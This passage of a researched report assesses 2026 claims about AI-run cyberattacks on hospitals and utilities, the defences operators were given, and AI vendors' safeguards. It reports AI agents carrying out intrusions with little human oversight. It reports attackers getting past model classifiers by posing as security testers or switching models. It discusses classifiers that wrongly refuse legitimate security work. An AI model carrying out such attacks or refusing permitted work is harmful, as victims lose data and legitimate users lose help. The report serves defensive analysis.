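No public evidence connects any of these cases to OT.

Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article in The Hill, reports that GTIG placed the threat at "Stage 5" on Google's own scale, in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. That is a sensible description of the table, and much more modest than the phrase in the statement.

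Google's boldest claim was that attackers had used exploit_agent to fully automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time, with no person involved. Otto's article opens by describing a cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Google's claim covers only finding and exploiting a flaw, not who ran the later steps. Somebody also had to set up the system and pay for its models.

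Calling this "discovery" is also an overstatement, since exploit_agent looks for flaws that the software's maker has already found and fixed. The Changsha operators in Anthropic's September account had their agents search for flaws that nobody had reported, which is harder.

Google's claim that this was the first time holds if only successful automated attacks count. Unit 42 described another case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker controlled a DeepSeek-based agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked for targets, found exploit tools and started attacks on its own. Its search for targets made it more autonomous in that respect than anything Google has described, but the confirmed damage came from break-ins the hacker carried out by hand. In Google's case, the stolen data on the server does not prove that exploit_agent stole it.

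Google's wording is defensible, since people call a taxi autonomous if it drives itself, even though the passenger chooses the destination. VAPOR PANDA's operator had perhaps half an hour for each target, and the thief in the September case could leave the agents to deal with their own failures. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who has no obvious reason to support a rival's wording, also concluded that frameworks like ARTEX now run sustained operations "with minimal human intervention".

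However, Amazon also sells cloud security, and some of those who agree with Google have ties to it. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" within a few weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google owns, and call GTIG their "internal partners". Their evidence is still valuable because, for one attack, they had both the operator's leaked logs and the victim's records, the combination most likely to show what the agents did.

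"Automated" would have been a better word than "autonomous". Plant operators would understand that attacks are faster and more numerous, without inferring that AI systems have started choosing to attack people. Attacks have still changed since spring. In April Google had not yet widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale, but by October one group had used agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

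### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

Hultquist gave a calmer account of the same findings. He said in Matthews' article that attackers mostly use no groundbreaking methods and "are still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed". This is compatible with Google's slogan, which is about who does the work rather than which weaknesses attackers use, but the two give very different impressions of what a hospital should worry about.

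Most of the evidence supports Hultquist. exploit_agent works only against customers who have not installed a fix. ARTEX got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. An organisation that had fixed the old weaknesses would have stopped many of these attacks.

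Calling these flaws "known" slightly understates the risk, because a company may not know that its own supplier portal has a flaw of a familiar kind, and no software maker will send out a fix. Such flaws used to be fairly safe because few attackers had time to look for them. The FBI found that ARTEX is good at attacking neglected systems, which suggests that obscurity now gives less protection, especially to organisations with many old applications and few people to maintain them.

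Attackers are also exploiting more flaws that are truly new. Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 400 months. But one group may use several in a single campaign, which makes the jump less surprising. The jump also covers only one month, and people may have found many of the flaws without AI. Even 22 is small compared with the number of known flaws that attackers can choose from, so Hultquist's "for the most part" still holds.

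### How much of the August warning these cases bear out

The part of Google's warning about legitimate hacking tools has held up best. The August warning was mainly about what hackers wanted to do, but by December several investigators had seen them do it. Attackers, both criminal and state-backed, used ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, which were all published for testing, against organisations that had not agreed to a test. The frameworks could often do most of the technical work.

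The evidence about the targets is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The FBI named energy, healthcare and manufacturing among the sectors under attack, and CISA has helped infrastructure operators after incidents. Neither has published enough detail to show whether the attackers were especially interested in hospitals and power companies or the agents simply came across their exposed systems.

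These cases provide no evidence for the part of the warning about disruption. The attackers wanted passwords, personal data, money, long-term access and free use of AI models. None is known to have locked a hospital's records or changed what a machine was doing.

This is only limited comfort for hospitals. Ransomware gangs need administrator access, and ARTEX has helped attackers get it in under three hours. A gang that wanted to stop a hospital's work could use ARTEX for every step but the last, then deploy ordinary ransomware. A power grid is better protected if its control systems are really separate from its office computers.

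## Defences built during 2026 and their limits

Most of the advice that hospitals and power companies received in 2026 about AI-assisted attacks would have been good ten years earlier. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a 22 June statement by senior officials of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warned that AI would transform hacking within months. The officials recommended five actions that they admitted "are not new": connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing updates faster, dealing with equipment that no longer gets updates, controlling who can log in, and preparing for a break-in. In *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), also from June, the security company ZeroFox described a toolkit that criminals had built with AI. It thought such tools probably lowered the skill an attacker needs, but did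 not change what defenders should do first.

The advice fits the evidence, since the agents seen in the autumn mostly got in through weak passwords and neglected systems. Organisations had heard it for years, but many had not followed it because they lacked money or staff or could not shut down their machines, and AI has not removed those obstacles.

### Keeping intruders away from the machines

In CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, four American agencies told operators to take control equipment off the public internet, replace default passwords, protect remote access with a private connection and a second login check, separate the office and control networks, and practise running the equipment by hand. The first two steps are cheap and would have blocked the simplest attacks on industrial controllers in 2026.

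The defences are harder to apply than they sound, because an operator may not know what is connected. The NSA and its partner agencies warned in August that outside contractors may have remote access to controllers without the owner realising that the equipment is exposed. Their first recommendation was therefore an inventory of controllers. They also recommended unidirectional gateways, which let data out of the control network but let nothing back in. Office staff could still see how much water a plant is pumping, but an intruder on the office network could not use that link to send commands to the pumps.

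Updates are a bigger problem in hospitals. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), many infusion pumps, imaging systems and wearable monitors run operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. A hospital can't patch these devices, so it can only replace them or restrict what else on the network can reach them.

Mandiant's specialists wrote Google's October guidance on ARTEX and similar frameworks, which they described as a new kind of "machine-speed" intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups, the services that check who is logging in, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Mandiant advised organisations to secure these systems first. For a hospital, this could mean keeping a copy of its records that nobody can delete with an ordinary administrator's password, since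 ARTEX can quickly give attackers administrator access.

In March, Mandiant updated its guide to resisting destructive attacks, according to TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes* (2026). The new edition covers the misuse of device-management platforms, which IT departments use to control all their staff's laptops and phones. An intruder who takes over such a platform may be able to erase all of those devices at once, using a legitimate tool.

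Defenders can also make an agent's speed less useful. In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November post for the security consultancy TrustedSec, Justin Elze argued that frameworks like ARTEX get results through persistence and a huge number of attempts, so defenders should stop allowing them unlimited tries. A supplier portal, for example, can lock an account after ten wrong passwords instead of accepting endless guesses. Limits like this are inexpensive, but they won't stop an agent that has found a working password.

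### Disconnecting the control network

Some governments have asked operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for the more drastic step of cutting their vital control systems off from the internet and every other network. *CI Fortify* (2025), published by Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, sets a target of keeping essential services running for three months while those systems are isolated, and of being able to rebuild them quickly. In July 2026 the directorate and CISA published more detailed instructions (CISA, 2026).

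The instructions in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) use two easily confused terms, physical separation and isolation. Physical separation means that the control network shares no active equipment with other networks. Isolation means that the operator can disconnect that network and keep operating. An operator usually has to build physical separation before it can rely on isolation.

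The guide uses a fictional electricity company to show how an operator could disconnect in stages as a threat grows:

1. Stop staff who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop access from inside the company's own offices as well.
3. Cut every connection between the office and control networks.
4. Cut the less important connections between control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

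Each stage makes the company harder to attack but also harder to run. Hidden dependencies are a particular danger. A control system that relies on the office network to check passwords or set its clocks may fail when it is disconnected. The agencies therefore want operators to test all vital systems together before an emergency. They also advise treating any connection from a telephone company as hostile, which is sensible because the attackers in the Polish case crossed from a wind farm to a heating plant through a private cellular network.

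Isolation creates risks of its own. Disconnected machines miss updates, outside specialists can see less of what is happening, and staff have to carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected. A company that isolates its controllers therefore gives up some of the fast patching that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. This is usually worthwhile for a plant that can update its controllers only once a year, because few intruders will get the chance to exploit an old flaw in an isolated controller.

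A hospital's equivalent of running equipment by hand is treating patients with paper records, telephones and staff who can work without computers. In the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *What Healthcare Leaders Need to Know about Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), John Riggi of the American Hospital Association warned that outages can last weeks. Kettering Health took 13 days to restore the main parts of its records system in 2025, and the American healthcare provider AnMed needed two weeks to get its staff back into its systems in August 2026, so rehearsing for a weekend without computers is not enough preparation.

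### What a small organisation can afford

A town with three employees at its water plant could carry out some of these steps but not others. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Step | Main cost | Realistic for a small utility or hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace default passwords and add a second login check | Staff time | Yes, except on equipment too old to support it |
| Take controllers off the internet | A contractor's visit and less convenient remote access | Usually |
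| Rehearse working without computers | Staff time | Yes |
| Have someone watch the network day and night | A yearly service contract | Only with outside money |
| Separate office and control networks physically | New equipment and a redesign | Gradually |
| Replace unsupported medical devices | Large purchases | Over several years |

CISA offers free scans that look for weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems but don't fix them. WaterISAC's *Water Sector Cyber Resilience Briefing* (2026) promotes the service to water utilities, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses* mentions similar free scans for rural hospitals. A scan is probably the best place for a small organisation to start, because an AI agent looking for easy targets would find many of the same weaknesses.

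DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, examined security companies' free offers to water utilities and found that most were useless. Cybersecurity Dive quoted its co-founder Jake Braun calling them "free like a puppy". Some required an expensive device, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

Franklin then tried paying for the whole service, opening the Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association on 7 August, shortly after the July attack on community water utilities in Minnesota. About a dozen states had since reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Five security firms will provide free monitoring to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people.

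This design is better because someone at the security firm reads the alarms. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that utilities of that size make up more than 90% of the country's 50,000 community water systems. That means over 45,000 could qualify. If each of the five firms took on 1,000 of them, the programme would reach only about one in nine.

In testimony in May, Nicole Tisdale asked Congress to fund a "circuit rider" programme for rural water, in which specialists travel from one utility to the next (Tisdale (2026), in *Tisdale Testimony*). Tisdale also wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to develop AI tools for small utilities. The travelling specialists would probably help more at first, since utilities need people to change the passwords and disconnect the controllers. Microsoft offers rural hospitals an assessment, staff training and affordable software, according to the American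 Hospital Association's *Cybersecurity and Risk Advisory Services*.

### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

Google's answer to faster attackers is to automate much of the defence. In June Joyce described a continuous cycle of four steps to Congress:

- **Prepare.** AI agents map an organisation's systems and imitate an attacker, to find out which sensitive systems an outsider could actually reach.
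- **Scan and prioritise.** Models search software for flaws, then rank them by how reachable and important the affected systems are.
- **Remediate.** CodeMender writes a repair, tests it and applies it.
- **Monitor.** Other agents watch the running systems for intruders, because scanning code cannot stop an attack through a flaw nobody has found.

Ranking flaws may help an ordinary organisation most. Attackers never exploit most flaws, so a hospital gains more by picking out the few dangerous ones than by working through the whole list in order. A flaw that outsiders can't reach can wait, but it becomes urgent if an intruder gets inside by another route.

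Google has published few measurements of the whole cycle. In *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, reported that the bank Morgan Stanley cut its average time to detect threats from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. deSouza called this a 99.9% reduction, which would mean detecting threats in under three seconds. A cut to 90 seconds is a reduction of about 97%, which is still large. deSouza also called the same 90 seconds a "resolution" time, but resolving an attack is much harder than noticing one. A large bank also has far more money and staff than a water utility.

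There is more evidence for the individual tools. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind developed with Google's vulnerability researchers, reads a program's code, predicts where it might fail, and runs the program to check. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found a zero-day, a flaw that only attackers had known about, in SQLite, a database program built into a huge number of devices. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use a flaw in SQLite, and Big Sleep located it in time for a fix. This is probably the best evidence that an AI tool can find a zero-day before attackers use it, although the discovery also depended on good intelligence about the attackers' plans.

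CodeMender uses debuggers and other testing tools to trace a flaw to its cause, writes a fix, and checks that the fix removes the flaw without breaking anything else. When Google DeepMind announced it in October 2025, the tool had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed every fix before sending it. Eight months later, Joyce testified that CodeMender applies fixes "at machine speed", which removes the human bottleneck. She did not say how many fixes it had made or give an error rate, so it is hard to judge whether the tool had become reliable enough to work without human review.

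Repairing flaws currently matters more than finding them. CodeMender initially made 12 fixes a month. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to repair the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic reported finding with Mythos. CodeMender has surely become faster since, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to accept its changes.

Hospitals and power companies will mostly benefit from CodeMender indirectly. It changes a program's source code, the version that programmers write, and a hospital seldom has the source code of the products it buys. The supplier has to make the repair and send out an update. The hospital still has to install the update, and installation was already the slow step.

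Installing security fixes automatically is riskier on industrial machines that must not stop than on web servers. A web company can install a fix on a few of its servers, watch for errors and restore the old version within minutes. Users may notice nothing worse than a page that fails to load. A controller in a chemical plant may have to restart to load new software, which may leave the process uncontrolled until the restart is complete. Even a correct fix can cause trouble. For example, a controller that starts rejecting badly formed messages may also reject readings from a 20-year-old sensor that has always sent its messages that way.

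Much simpler updates have caused serious disruption without any attack. In March 2008 an engineer installed an update on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system, the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for two days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to cancel operations.

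NSA and its partners told owners of Siemens controllers to install critical fixes as soon as possible, but first to test every update away from the working plant and check that it is compatible with their other equipment. An AI tool could speed up that testing if the operator has a good copy of the plant to test on, but small operators rarely have one. For equipment that an operator can't patch, deSouza recommended monitoring instead. Monitoring is safer as long as the agent only raises an alarm. If the agent can also disconnect a suspicious computer on its own, the operator has to decide beforehand which computers it must never disconnect.

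### Limiting what models will do, and for whom

AI companies also try to keep their models from helping attackers, mainly by banning accounts and using classifiers that look for misuse. Attackers can pose as security testers, as APT31 did with Gemini, and ZeroFox thought the criminals behind the ransomware toolkit had probably done the same. Stricter classifiers would stop more of these impostors, but also more real testers.

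Suppose that one in every 1,000 hacking-related requests is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones. More than 90% of the blocked requests would be legitimate, even though the classifier would judge about 99% of all requests correctly. These numbers are invented, but as long as attackers are a small minority of users, legitimate users will bear most of the inconvenience.

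Safeguards against hacking can also block legitimate work, which helps explain why security researchers complain about refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it warned that its systems might mistake legitimate security work for misuse and send the request to a less capable model. Some developers soon complained that this had happened to them during ordinary programming. OpenAI considered the model good enough at hacking to justify some such mistakes. It offered people who verify their identity fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic set up a similar scheme in April for professionals whom its safeguards were blocking.

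In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic argued that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, so defenders needed a head start before such abilities spread.

The choice of organisations makes sense if the aim is to repair widely used software, because one fix by Microsoft protects thousands of hospitals. But it leaves many organisations with good reason to worry dependent on others for protection. In August a blockchain industry group wrote to the leading AI companies asking for access to their recent models, according to Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops*. The industry has a strong case, because hackers took $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency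 exchange in 2025. However, each organisation that gets access is another place from which a criminal could steal it, and at least one criminal has already attacked AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model.

The larger limit is that attackers can switch models if one starts refusing their requests. ARTEX's users mostly ran it on DeepSeek, but *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that ARTEX also works with GLM and Kimi, two other families of Chinese models.

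Developers may also be using American models to improve these alternatives. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers (NSA, 2026). Distillation requires many answers, so AI companies can slow it by closing accounts and restricting access. However, nobody can take back a model's files once a company has published them.

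Anthropic has written that the scaffolding around a model, which includes the harness, will increasingly set dangerous attackers apart. The Chinese spies in its November 2025 case received the highest possible risk score, 100, although they used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. They were dangerous because of how they used an agent to coordinate the attack. An AI company can refuse requests to its own model but cannot control a harness someone else built.

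Restrictions therefore mainly delay attackers. The delay can help a lot, because an attacker who has to use a six-month-old model will find fewer flaws and make more mistakes. How much a hospital benefits depends on whether its suppliers fix their software during those months and whether the hospital installs the fixes.

### What the US government added

American officials mostly gave operators advice in 2026. CISA announced its own version of CI Fortify on 5 May and asked operators to plan for a crisis in which the internet, telephone networks and suppliers may be unreliable and an intruder may already be inside the control network. The programme is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that it will be hard to ignore in later lawsuits and insurance disputes. That gives large power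 companies a reason to comply, but it doesn't help small utilities that can't afford the work.

The most disputed measure was an offensive one. On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme that lets private American companies, under federal control, spy on and disrupt foreign cybercrime groups. It came with a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The memorandum covers cybercrime in general, which would include ransomware gangs that use AI.

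Risky Bulletin described the main conditions. Officials from both the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing. Companies need vetted staff and secure facilities, and must set aside $1 million to cover damage from mistakes. Officials may not approve an operation that could kill someone. If a company accidentally disrupts an uninvolved American system, it must stop and report what happened. The programme was due to be running by about 11 October.

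The White House argued that the government had made too little use of private companies' skills. It pointed to the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*. Some evidence also suggests that attacking criminals' systems works. In February 2024, police seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. The gang was back online within a week but never regained its position, and the research firm Chainalysis estimates that total ransom payments fell by about a third that year.

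Critics worried most about operations hitting the wrong target. Dave Wilburn, whose post Risky Bulletin quoted, did not trust the administration to identify criminals correctly or to protect contractors if something went wrong. Jamie MacColl predicted that an American contractor would eventually ruin a long European police investigation. Others doubted that the memorandum would protect companies from lawsuits by innocent people they harm. Aaron Cooper and Philip Chertoff also thought it raised new questions for participating companies (Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*).

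The way attackers now use AI raises the risk of hitting the wrong target. In the case Google described in September, the attacker ran the AI agents from a victim's cloud, so a contractor who shut down the source would have shut down part of a victim's business. If the victim were a hospital, $1 million might not cover the damage. Agents may also help a gang rebuild its servers faster, which would shorten the benefit of destroying them.

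The programme also does little about the best-documented attacks on physical equipment. Hackers linked to Iran changed the programs in American industrial controllers, and hackers who were probably Russian stopped a turbine in Poland. The memorandum targets criminal organisations, so it would apply to a ransomware gang that threatens a hospital, but probably not to either of these groups.
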